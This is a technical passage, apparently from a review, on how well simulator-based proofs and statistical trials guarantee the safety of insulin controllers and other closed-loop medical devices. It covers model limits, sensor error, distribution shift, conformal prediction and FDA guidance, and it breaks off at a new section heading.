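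It is hard to know how wide the parameter box should be. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that the model behind the first UVA/Padova simulator came from measurements of 204 healthy people. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that no reliable parameter distribution existed for people with type 1 diabetes. The developers therefore changed some of the averages, for example by raising basal glucose production, and assumed that people with diabetes differ from each other as much as healthy people do.

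The 2013 version deliberately leaves out the most unusual virtual patients. To avoid implausible combinations of parameters, its developers discard patients beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the parameters vary together. They also discard adults for whom one unit of insulin covers more than 30 grams of carbohydrate. Such adults, if they exist, would be very sensitive to insulin, so this rule removes the people most prone to an overdose.

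Suppose a tester shows that a controller fails for at most 1% of this trimmed population. If the original distribution was right and the controller fails for everyone in the discarded 5%, it could fail for almost 6% of real patients. Some of the discarded patients are probably impossible, but the tester can't tell which ones from their distance from the average.

### Mechanisms that the equations leave out

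Closed-loop trials in real patients revealed that the simulator's 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. The 2013 version multiplies insulin's effect on glucose use by $1+r_1\cdot\text{risk}$, so that insulin acts more strongly at low glucose. The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above its basal level, grows as glucose falls, and stays constant below 60 mg/dL. The parameter $r_1$ differs between virtual patients.

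Because of this mechanism, the proof might not hold for Ben. The bedtime dose raises his remote insulin action to 0.015 per minute, just below the limit of 0.016 at 70 mg/dL. If insulin became 7% more effective at low glucose, Ben would leave the safe range. The proof would still be correct for the Bergman model's three equations, which don't include this effect.

The developers also added the glucagon response, which raises low glucose and so works in Ben's favour. This response weakens over years of diabetes, so they assigned each virtual patient a duration of the disease. Dalla Man and colleagues note that published studies differ on how fast it declines.

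The researchers tested part of the new model on data from 32 patients in whom doctors lowered glucose by 1 mg/dL per minute until it reached 50 mg/dL. They fitted the Bergman model, with the stronger insulin action added, to the data from before glucose reached 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. As they expected, the predictions were too low, because this model has no hormonal response to low glucose. But the gap shows only that something raised glucose, not that glucagon did.

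According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2017 version also added the dawn phenomenon (a rise in glucose in the early morning), several types of insulin absorption, a model of sensor error and daily variation in insulin sensitivity. Visentin modelled that variation using data from 20 patients, in whom he distinguished seven daily patterns. Average sensitivity was lowest at breakfast, but the difference between meals was not statistically significant in this small, varied group.

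The simulator still leaves out some mechanisms. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that it doesn't model physical activity. Illness, prescription drugs and alcohol can also change a patient's response temporarily, and pregnancy changes insulin needs over months.

A proof that allows parameters to change during treatment can cover some of these effects without new equations. For example, a wider range for insulin sensitivity can account for exercise or for the stronger insulin action at low glucose. This doesn't work for every mechanism. No choice of parameters in the Glycemic Safety Tube's three equations adds the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin.

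A statistical test can account for a mechanism missing from the model only if that mechanism occurs during the test. If a trial excludes pregnant women, its failure rate doesn't apply to them. If patients stay in bed throughout, the trial provides no evidence about how the controller handles exercise, even though every participant is able to exercise.

### Do virtual patients behave like real ones?

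Visentin compared both early versions of the simulator with measurements from 24 people with type 1 diabetes. Each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions, which gave 96 glucose curves. For each curve, he gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real patient and picked the virtual adult whose glucose matched best. He then used an error grid, a method for judging glucose sensors, to classify each difference between real and simulated glucose by how clinically dangerous it would be.

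| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose values matched accurately or with harmless error | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |
| Values from 70 to 180 mg/dL matched this well | – | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| High-glucose values matched this well | – | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Average time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |

The 2013 version matches real hypoglycaemia much better than the 2008 version, although it overestimates the time spent in hypoglycaemia by about half. For a safety test, that is better than underestimating it, as the 2008 version did.

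The comparison is also easy to pass. Visentin picked each virtual patient after seeing the real glucose curve, so the results show that the simulator can reproduce such a curve, not that it can predict one. The best matches differed from the real patients by an average of 18% in body weight and 67% in the amount of carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin. No single virtual patient could match both the dinner and breakfast glucose curves of the same person.

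When Visentin considered only virtual patients with a similar carbohydrate ratio, eight of the 96 curves had no match, and all eight included hypoglycaemia. He attributes the missing matches to real patients using a ratio that gave them too much insulin. This is plausible, but it means the simulator was worst at matching the patients who were in danger. Even if all 24 patients had been matched perfectly, up to 12% of the population could still be unlike any virtual patient, at 95% confidence.

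In a second study, Visentin fitted the 2013 model to 47 patients, who each spent three 23-hour periods in a clinic. The model described their glucose well once he let insulin sensitivity and the speed of digestion differ between meals. The estimated parameters were distributed similarly to the simulator's. However, his method used the simulator's distribution as its starting assumption, which pulls the estimates towards it, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

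### Errors in the sensor

A person who rolls onto their glucose sensor during sleep can make its reading drop, an effect known as pressure-induced sensor attenuation. The controller then withholds insulin that the patient needs. The error can last as long as the person lies there, and it always lowers the reading, so averaging several readings doesn't remove it.

A proof covers sensor errors only up to the size it assumes. The flowpipe proof for overnight insulin treatment allowed errors of up to 10 mg/dL. The simulated sensor in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* has an average error of 0.76 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 11 mg/dL. If its errors follow a normal distribution, more than a third are larger than 10 mg/dL in either direction. The researchers consider this sensor a worst case, but a real sensor could be considerably more accurate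 and still make errors larger than the proof allows every day.

Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, looked for situations where sensor errors cause trouble. They tested the actual software of a controller that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, stops the pump if the prediction is low and adds insulin if it is high. An earlier version had done well in clinical trials. The researchers defined ten kinds of undesirable behaviour and simulated evenings with a dinner and a snack. A search program chose the meals, the insulin doses and about 120 sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL each.

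The program found eight of the ten. In some runs, the controller resumed insulin delivery while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. In another, it briefly stopped the pump at about 400 mg/dL. Twice, patients became hypoglycaemic under the controller although their glucose would have stayed above 80 mg/dL without it. Sensor error seemed to be the main cause.

These failures were not especially hard to find. The program picked values at random and found insulin being resumed too early five times in about two hours. Judging by its speed in other searches, that is roughly one failure per 30 to 40 simulations, a figure the paper doesn't give. The rate for real patients could be very different, because real sensor errors don't jump around evenly between −20 and +20 mg/dL. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call this range coarse and want to estimate how likely each failure is before anyone changes the software.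 Their patient model also had no hormonal response to low glucose.

An error that depends on the patient is harder to notice. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and they can read too high in people with darker skin. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for manufacturers, also applies to ventilators that adjust the oxygen supply based on these readings. Such a ventilator could give some patients too little oxygen while it displays a normal oxygen level.

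A trial on real patients would miss this problem if it used the same oximeter to judge their safety. Diabetes research has the same problem, because time in range is often calculated from the readings of the sensor that controls the pump. A population guarantee therefore needs an independent measurement of the outcome for at least some patients. In both of Visentin's comparisons, for instance, the glucose values came from blood samples.

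*The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* describes a simulation in which 100 virtual adults used models of 43 commercial finger-prick meters and one perfect meter for 30 days each. The meters' bias and random error both affected the patients' results.

### What patients do with the device

Many insulin systems rely on the patient to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. The average virtual adult in the 2013 simulator uses about 42.5 units of insulin a day, and one unit covers about 16 grams of carbohydrate. By a common rule of thumb, one unit lowers this person's glucose by 1700/42.5 = 40 mg/dL. If they enter 30 grams too much, they get about 1.9 extra units, which lower their glucose by about 75 mg/dL. If their glucose would otherwise have ended up at 120 mg/dL, it falls to 45, well into level 2 hypoglycaemia, unless the controller cuts later doses in time.

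The opposite mistake leaves glucose high. In one simulation by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the patient took too little insulin for a meal and the controller didn't add enough to make up for it. Glucose was above 180 mg/dL for almost 95% of the simulation and above 300 for more than three hours.

Designers can account for wrong meal entries in a proof by assuming a maximum error for each meal, but the proof then doesn't cover any patient who makes a larger error. They can also build a controller that doesn't use meal entries, like the Glycemic Safety Tube. The proof then depends only on how fast glucose from the meal enters the blood.

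A trial's results reflect errors in meal entries only if patients estimate their own meals. Visentin's first 24 patients all got nearly the same breakfast, averaging 52.9 grams of carbohydrate with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is ideal for testing a model of digestion, but it excludes the mistakes people make at home. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* adds to the simulator a model of how people treat themselves, based on published studies. That model can reproduce only the habits those studies recorded.

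Automation can change how its users behave. The FDA warns that users may trust a device too much, monitor it less closely and gradually lose the skill to take over. A short trial may end before these changes appear.

### Estimating how many types are still unseen

A sample of real patients gives some idea of how many future patients will be unlike any of them. Suppose doctors sort 300 patients into types, for instance by their other illnesses and medicines, and six patients are each the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of future patients who will be of a type not yet seen is

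$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of patients}}=\frac{6}{300}=2\%.$$

I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works because the next patient from the same population is much like a patient taken out of the sample at random. Six of the 300 patients have a type that none of the other 299 have, so the chance that the next patient's type is new is about six in 300.

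A sample can miss many types of patient when each type is rare. Suppose there are 20 rare conditions, each affecting 1 in 1,000 people, that nobody has more than one of them, and that everyone else belongs to a few common types. A sample of 300 people has a 74% chance of missing any given condition. On average, about 15 of the conditions don't appear in the sample, and together they affect 1.5% of the population. Between four and five appear exactly once on average, and dividing that number by 300 also gives an estimate of 1.5% for the unseen share.

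The method assumes that the doctors choose patients independently and at random, and that future patients come from the same population. A trial that turns away people with kidney disease will therefore underestimate the number of unseen types. The doctors must also define the types in advance and recognise each patient's type correctly. If they count every patient as a separate type, the estimate is 100%, and if they assign everyone to one type, it is zero. They can't sort patients by a mechanism that nobody has discovered.

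Even if all these assumptions hold, an estimate based on a count of six is imprecise. Chance could easily produce that count if the expected number were anywhere from about 2 to 13, so the true share could be roughly 0.7% to 4.4%. The estimate also doesn't show whether patients of the unseen types are in danger.

The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for a proof than for a population guarantee. If all 300 patients stayed safe, the 1% bound on the failure rate already accounts for future patients of new types. But if the designers build a model that correctly describes only the types in the sample, about 2% of future patients will not be covered by the proof.

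### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's nonbinding guidance addresses all four kinds of unmodelled patient. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whom the device is for, who shouldn't use it, and how patients differ from each other and over time. The ranges of variation should cover normal and worst-case clinical conditions in the intended population. Manufacturers should also consider other treatments, sensor faults and misuse. Because they can only plan for problems they can foresee, the FDA also recommends fallback modes, which the device switches to when it detects a fault.

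For patient models, the FDA makes several recommendations:

- The model used to test a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it, and may include more of the body's responses.
- Manufacturers should compare the model's predictions with independent data that they didn't use to develop it.
- They should show that the processes left out of the model are unlikely to affect the results.
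- If they rely on mathematical analysis, they should explain how its simplifying assumptions limit the conclusions and how the device's safety features make up for this.

How much evidence a model needs depends on its context of use, meaning its role in testing the device. For this assessment, the guidance refers manufacturers to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on the credibility of computational models. Under these recommendations, a proof like the one for the Glycemic Safety Tube could support an application, but the manufacturer would have to explain why three equations are enough.

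The recommendations on models date from 2023. A new quality management rule for device manufacturers, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026. The FDA considers the rule's requirements substantially similar to the old ones and encourages manufacturers to review them. The guidance gives no specific advice on controllers that use machine learning, and manufacturers should discuss these controllers with the FDA.

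In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) examine an insulin controller and warn that its predictions can be wrong when real patients differ from the virtual patients used for training. Their proposed safety argument requires developers to state whether each claim applies to one patient or to a population. It also requires the controller to stop safely when it can no longer be trusted. Stopping safely could protect a patient the model does not describe, but only if the device detects the problem before it delivers the insulin.

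### Why simulation replaced animals but not people

Developers used to test insulin controllers on animals before human trials. As Cobelli (2022) explains in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, they can now go straight from simulation to human trials, which saves years. For other closed-loop devices, the FDA still recommends animal tests for questions that analysis, laboratory tests and clinical studies can't answer.

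An animal is also only a model of a human patient. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify their choice of animal given its different anatomy and physiology, and to consider how variation between animals differs from variation between people. A simulator based on human data can do better in these respects. It can also test many more situations, since it simulates a day of treatment in less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

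Human trials test a controller on real patients, who have all the mechanisms of the human body, including those that nobody has put into a model. Researchers discovered through such trials that the 2008 simulator produced too little hypoglycaemia. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in patients. Simulations help developers test extreme situations and rule out poor designs before anyone is at risk.

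However, human trials are too small to find every problem. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that only monitoring hundreds of thousands of users after a device is on the market will reveal rare and dangerous defects, which are expensive to fix by then.

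## What happens when the patient population changes?

A controller that did well in its trial may later treat different people. Doctors may prescribe it to children, a clinic may open in a district where kidney disease is common, and long-term users grow older. Each of these changes causes a distribution shift, a difference between the population that supplied the evidence and the population the device now treats.

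A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on how common each kind of patient is, but a population guarantee does. The bedtime controller's proof for insulin sensitivities from 4 to 15 would still hold if people like Ben rose from 9.5% of the population to 90%. But the claim that at most 1% of patients leave the safe range would become false if the share of people like Cleo grew from 0.5% to 2%.

The proof would also remain valid after this change, but it would apply to 98% of patients instead of 99.5%. Neither guarantee applies to a patient with a sensitivity of 25, who is outside the box and unlike anyone in the sampled population.

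### A subgroup that grows from 2% to 20%

Suppose a controller fails for 20% of people with advanced kidney disease and for 0.1% of everyone else. If people with the disease make up 2% of patients, the overall failure rate is

$$0.02\times 20\% + 0.98\times 0.1\% = 0.5\%.$$

At a specialist clinic where they make up 20% of patients, it is

$$0.20\times 20\% + 0.80\times 0.1\% = 4.1\%.$$

Anyone who knows the failure rate in each group can do this calculation. Often, though, the manufacturer knows only the overall rate of 0.5% and has to use the size of the shift to work out how much higher that rate could go.

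One measure of the shift is the total variation distance, the smallest share of patients that would have to be replaced to turn the old population into the new one, which is 18% here. In the worst case, every patient who leaves was safe and every newcomer fails, so the failure rate is at most 0.5% + 18% = 18.5%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for guarantees based on a sample. The guaranteed share falls by the total variation distance, and the confidence level stays the same.

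Another measure is the largest likelihood ratio, the largest factor by which any type of patient has become more common. People with kidney disease are 10 times as common at the clinic, and everyone else is slightly less common, so failures can be at most 10 times as common. This gives a bound of 5.0%, which is much closer to the true 4.1% because it accounts for the newcomers' resemblance to patients already in the old population, most of whom were safe.

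The total variation distance sometimes gives a better bound than the likelihood ratio. If a very rare type of patient grows from 0.001% of the population to 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 100 and gives a bound of 50%, while the total variation distance is 0.1% and gives a bound of 0.6%. If the new population includes a type of patient that the old one didn't, the likelihood ratio is infinite and gives no bound.

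To use the total variation bound, the manufacturer has to know the largest share of patients that could have been replaced. To use the likelihood ratio, it needs the largest factor by which the share of any type of patient could have grown, including types that differ in ways nobody records. The original trial can't provide either number, so someone has to monitor who uses the device.

A manufacturer who expects a shift can ask for stronger evidence in advance. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% after any tenfold increase, the trial has to show a rate of at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 safe patients instead of 299. If the manufacturer knows only that up to 18% of patients may be replaced, no trial is large enough to guarantee 1%, because the bound can never fall below 18%.

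Guarantees for each group named in advance are less sensitive to shifts. If a controller fails for at most 1% of each age group, it fails for at most 1% of any mixture of those groups, as long as the patients within each group stay the same. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this idea to prediction ranges. Its guarantee covers any shift whose likelihood ratio is bounded and is a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, such as one function for each age group.

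However, a random sample gives little information about a small group. A sample of 300 patients contains about six with advanced kidney disease. If one of the six fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the group's failure rate is 58%. A rate that high would hardly matter while the group makes up 2% of patients, but at the specialist clinic it would mean that almost 12% of all patients fail.

### New age groups, new types of diabetes and gradual drift

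After some changes in the patient population, almost none of the old evidence applies. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulator in which the children weigh between 24 and 46 kg and the adults between 63 and 111 kg. These ranges don't overlap, so a parameter box for the adults contains no children, the total variation distance between the two groups is 100%, and the likelihood ratio is infinite. Adolescents weigh between 38 and 69 kg, which overlaps with both groups, so a child who keeps using the same device will eventually outgrow the range for which its designers proved it safe.

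Moving from type 1 to type 2 diabetes changes the model's equations as well as its parameter values. People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it weakly. For those who use a pump, the simulator assumes about 25% of normal insulin-producing function and includes equations for insulin release. A proof based on a type 1 model without these equations leaves out insulin release, and widening the parameter box may not fix that.

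Patients can also change gradually. Suppose the fall in glucose per unit of insulin follows the log-normal distribution from the earlier dosing example, and the dose is safe for 99% of patients. If an exercise programme makes everyone 10% more sensitive to insulin, the failure rate rises from 1% to 2.2%. The two bounds handle this poorly:

| Change | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Total variation bound | Likelihood ratio bound |
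|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup grows from 2% to 20% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| Rare type grows from 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.5% | at most 0.6% | 0.6% | 50% |
| Everyone becomes 10% more sensitive | 1.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | none |

In the last row, the total variation distance is large because it ignores how similar the new patients are to the old ones. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit because extremely sensitive patients, though still rare, become many times more common. If the doctor knows that nobody's sensitivity has risen by more than 10%, it is better to count the patients who would fail if their sensitivity rose by exactly 10%. This gives the correct answer of 2.2%.

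A patient can also change too slowly for a trial to capture. A three-day trial can include the daily rise and fall of insulin sensitivity, but not the effects of puberty or pregnancy. A worst-case proof that lets parameters vary over time holds for any length of time, as long as the parameters stay within the ranges it assumes.

### Prediction ranges that allow for a shift

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around a new prediction. Suppose a program predicts the lowest glucose each patient will reach overnight, and doctors record how far the prediction was above the actual low for each of 299 patients. If they sort these errors by size, the next patient's error is equally likely to fall in any of 300 places in the order, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 285th smallest error. If that error is 20 mg/dL, the controller can require a predicted low of at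 least 90 mg/dL. At least 95% of patients will then stay at or above 70 mg/dL, provided that the doctors collected the errors under the same dosing rule.

This argument fails if the next patient comes from a different population. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for two changes at once. Each patient's error may grow by up to $r$, as in gradual drift, and a share $\rho$ of patients may be replaced by anyone at all. For 95% coverage, the safety margin becomes

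$$\text{margin} = Q(0.95+\rho)+r,$$

where $Q(0.95+\rho)$ is the error that a share $0.95+\rho$ of the original population doesn't exceed.

If up to 2% of patients may be replaced and errors may grow by up to 5 mg/dL, the doctors have to use the 291st smallest error instead of the 285th and then add 5. Suppose the 291st is 26 mg/dL, which makes the margin 31. The controller then has to aim for a predicted low of at least 101 instead of 90, so every patient gets less insulin even if the shift never happens.

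The method only works if a small share of patients is replaced. If 5% may be replaced, no finite margin guarantees 95% coverage, because all the newcomers could have arbitrarily large errors. Allowing for replacements also requires more patients. Without a shift, 19 are enough for a 95% guarantee, though the margin may be very wide. If 4% may be replaced, 99 are needed. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes similar restrictions for a related method that checks systems while they are running.

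That method limits the shift by an f-divergence, a family of measures that compare how likely each outcome is before and after the shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies both approaches to safe planning, shows that for total variation the adjustment is again to subtract the size of the shift. Aolaritei and colleagues point out that their own approach, unlike bounded likelihood ratios, allows the newcomers to be unlike anyone in the original population.

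They tested the method on image datasets, including one with real-world shifts, but not on patients. A hospital would have to choose $r$ and $\rho$ itself, and the guarantee fails if the real shift is larger than the hospital assumed.

### How large a change reverses a trial's conclusion?

In *Robustness Evaluation of Computer-aided Clinical Trials for Medical Devices*, Jang, Pant and colleagues (2019) calculate the smallest change in the mix of patients that would reverse a trial's conclusion. They call this the trial's δ-robustness.

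One example is RIGHT, a five-year trial of implanted defibrillators in about 2,000 patients. These devices shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm, but they sometimes mistake a less dangerous rhythm for a dangerous one and treat the patient unnecessarily. RIGHT compared how well Vitality 2 and Medtronic devices avoid this mistake. According to Jang, Pant and colleagues, in *Computer-aided Clinical Trials for Medical Devices*, the trial's planners assumed that Vitality 2 would have a 25% lower risk of unnecessary treatment, but its risk turned out to be 34% higher.

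*Computer Aided Clinical Trials for Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Mangharam, 2018) reports a simulated version of the trial. A heart model generated 11,400 electrical signals covering 19 heart conditions, and models of both devices classified each signal as needing treatment or not.

| | Unnecessary treatment with Vitality 2 | Unnecessary treatment with Medtronic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with equal shares of each condition | 33.2% | 15.6% |
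| Simulation with the mix of conditions seen in RIGHT | 45.6% | 23.1% |
| Real trial | 62.2% | 45.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the mix of conditions, yet both rates rise by more than a third. Vitality 2 does worse in every row, so the comparison between the devices is more stable than the rates. Even with the correct mix, the simulated rates are 17 and 23 percentage points too low. Mangharam suggests this is partly because the published trial results didn't include the patients' heart rates during the different rhythms.

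The trial had ended years before this simulation, so the researchers already knew which device had done worse. They tried to use only information available when the trial was planned, at least for the first row. But knowing the answer can influence how researchers build a model and when they stop improving it. A correct prediction made before the trial would have been much stronger evidence.

To calculate δ-robustness, Jang and colleagues measure the difference between two mixes, $p$ and $q$, with the Hellinger distance:

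$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of rhythm $i$ in the two mixes. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no rhythm in common. The researchers began with equal shares of eight rhythms and tried random mixes at increasing distances until the conclusion changed. This gave a δ-robustness of 0.778.

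They call this value, 0.778, relatively large because the maximum is 1. But a mix of the eight rhythms can be at most 0.804 away from equal shares, and only when every episode has the same rhythm. At a distance of 0.778, a single rhythm must make up at least 98% of episodes. (The 0.804 and 98% figures are not in the paper.) If the estimate is right, almost no realistic mix would reverse the conclusion.

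Claims about failure rates can be far more fragile. In the kidney disease example, the claim that the controller fails for at most 1% of patients becomes false once the subgroup grows from 2% to about 4.5%. The claim's δ-robustness is only 0.05.

The researchers also calculated a weighted δ-robustness for many starting mixes. The plotted contours range from 0.05 to 0.35 before they added the trial's data and from 0.15 to 0.35 afterwards. These values can't be compared with 0.778 because the weight reflects how strongly the mix affects the result. A low value may mean either that the conclusion is easy to reverse or that the mix hardly matters. This ambiguity makes the weighted values a doubtful guide to which patients a trial should recruit, although Jang and colleagues propose using them this way.

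They also acknowledge that 0.778 is an upper bound on the true value, because they tried only a sample of mixes and could have missed one that reverses the conclusion at a smaller distance. Another limitation they acknowledge is that the method tests only one assumption at a time, and the mix of rhythms might matter more if the heart model were also wrong.

### Eight learning algorithms on unseen patients

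Kwon and colleagues used their simulator to test how well controllers trained by safe reinforcement learning work on new patients. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The safe versions also keep the average penalty for dangerous outcomes below a limit during training. This limit is weaker than both guarantees discussed so far because it applies only to an average, and only in the training environment.

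The study covered 72 settings, combining eight algorithms, three types of diabetes treatment (type 1 with a pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. In each setting, the algorithm learned to recommend insulin doses and meals for a single virtual patient over the equivalent of 47 years of treatment. The researchers then tested it for seven simulated days on the nine other patients of the same age group and diabetes type.

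| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points. PCPO didn't get worse, but it had never learned to control glucose. The other seven still met the clinical target of 70% on average, but a risk index that penalises both low and high glucose rose by 36% to 80%.

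Training on one patient makes this a severe test. The results show that success with one patient is poor evidence about others, even those of the same age with the same type of diabetes. They don't show that a population guarantee failed, because one patient can't support such a guarantee. Some of the loss may also occur because the unseen patients are harder to treat than the training patients. The researchers didn't train programs on the unseen patients to find out. The study also doesn't test what happens when a program trained on adults treats children.

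### A shield that carries no proof

To reduce the loss, Kwon and colleagues added a shield, a separate program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. The shield pairs each of the insulin doses that the controller ranks highest with every possible meal size. For each pair, it predicts the patient's glucose for up to two hours and applies a penalty if glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL or rise too high. The prediction model learned a set of typical glucose responses from simulated data and weights them to match the patient's recent readings.

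The shield improved time in range in most cases. The table shows the gain in percentage points on unseen patients.

| Patients | CPO | PPO-Lag | Range across all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 with a pump | +4.7 | +8.1 | −0.2 to +8.1 |
| Type 2 with a pump | +13.5 | +14.2 | +2.0 to +14.2 |
| Type 2 without a pump | +5.2 | +4.5 | +0.7 to +11.8 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 13–14% for strong baselines such as CPO and PPO-Lag, but the gains come only from type 2 patients with pumps.

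The researchers also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules, such as blocking insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. They consider it worse because it often lowered time in range and caused more high glucose. But in type 1 diabetes, with all eight algorithms, it prevented low glucose better than the predictive shield did. With CPO, the frequency of low-glucose events fell from 12.4% to 1.8% under the fixed rules, but only to 5.5% under the predictive shield. Since low glucose is the more urgent danger, the choice between the two shields is less clear than it seems from time in range alone.

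Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about the predictive shield, but it depends on a condition they haven't shown to hold. The condition is that, for any given action, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the predictions are never more than 10 mg/dL too high during the forecast period. If it holds, any action the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL throughout that period, also with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

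The predictor is learned from data, and nothing limits its error for a new patient. The researchers chose the margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the typical error in their main accuracy test. In another test, on unseen patients, the average error exceeded that margin in five of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type, and was about 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes.

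Even an accurate predictor would not quite be enough. The shield permits actions whose predicted glucose looks safe, so overestimates are more common among permitted actions than among all actions. If $\alpha$ is 1% and the shield permits a certain dose on one occasion in ten, all the errors could fall on those occasions, making up to 10% of the permitted doses unsafe.

The shield also only makes the actions it flags as risky less likely, without blocking them. It divides their weight by $e^{5}$, $e^{10}$ or $e^{15}$, depending on the algorithm. If a controller gave a risky dose 99 times the weight of a safe one before the penalty, it would still choose the risky dose 40% of the time under the smallest penalty.

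The shield makes no prediction checks while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in this range made it recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60, it recommends sugar and discourages all insulin. The simulator rejects insulin doses when glucose is below 70, so the missing checks matter most between 70 and 80 mg/dL, where the controller can still recommend a small, unchecked dose of insulin to a patient close to hypoglycaemia.

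## Can the two kinds of guarantee be combined?

A worst-case proof does not show how many real patients have parameters within the ranges it assumes. A population guarantee covers a stated share of patients, but only for the population and conditions tested. Researchers combine the two by counting the patients a proof covers, or by bounding the probability of harm when some quantities have known distributions and others only known ranges. They also extend population guarantees to similar populations and monitor treatment for signs that a proof no longer applies.

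### Counting the patients a proof covers

Suppose a proof shows that a controller keeps every patient in a region $R$ of the parameter space safe. An analyst then estimates the parameters of 100 randomly chosen patients who played no part in the choice of $R$, and all 100 lie inside it. By the zero-failure bound, at most 3% of the population lies outside, with 95% confidence. Everyone inside is safe, so for $N$ patients

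$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\theta\in R) \;\ge\; \beta^{1/N}\qquad\text{with confidence } 1-\beta.$$

Treating 100 patients without a failure would give the same 3%, but with the combination nobody has to try the controller on these patients, because the analyst can estimate their parameters from existing records. The designers can also revise the controller any number of times and reuse the same 100 patients, provided they prove each version safe for the same region. The proof also covers every meal pattern within its limits, not just the meals that participants in a trial happened to eat.

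The 100 patients must not influence the choice of region. A box drawn tightly around them contains all 100 by construction, but with 18 independent parameters it will miss about 30% of future patients on average.

*Learning-based Robust Optimization* (2017) therefore splits the data, using one part to set the region's shape, for instance an ellipsoid that reflects how the parameters vary together, and the other to set its size. *A data-driven robust optimization approach to scenario-based stochastic model predictive control* (2018) enlarges the region until it just encloses every case in the second part. With 100 patients in that part, the 3% bound still holds because they determine only one number, the region's size. If the designers leave out the most extreme patient to keep the region smaller, the bound rises to 4.7%.

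The region's shape can also be chosen with the treatment in mind. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) use flat-sided regions and have a program place the sides so that planning for the worst case inside harms the final decision as little as possible. For insulin, such a program might cut off a nearly empty corner of the box that would otherwise force everyone onto a low dose. Because the cuts are based on the data, the researchers recalibrate the region on independent data to restore its coverage.

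Analysts never know a patient's exact parameters. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (2024) points out that even the "true" parameters used for calibration are estimates. One solution is to count a patient as inside $R$ only if the whole 95% confidence region for their parameters lies in $R$. A patient who is outside is then counted as inside at most 5% of the time, which raises the bound only from 2.95% to 3.1%. The main drawback is that $R$ has to be larger to hold these confidence regions, so the controller has to be more cautious.

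Patients whose responses the model's equations don't reproduce are a bigger problem, because their best-fitting parameters may still lie well inside $R$. The analyst can also check whether the model reproduces each patient's recorded glucose, but records from an old treatment don't show how a patient responds to doses they have never had. A patient's parameters may also have moved outside $R$ since the records were made.

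If a region is too large to prove safe as a whole, analysts can verify sampled patients one at a time. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) draws parameter values from a given distribution, verifies each resulting model, and bounds the probability that a new draw will meet the specification. Several thousand samples gave tight bounds, but these hold only for the distribution that was sampled.

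### Known distributions and known ranges

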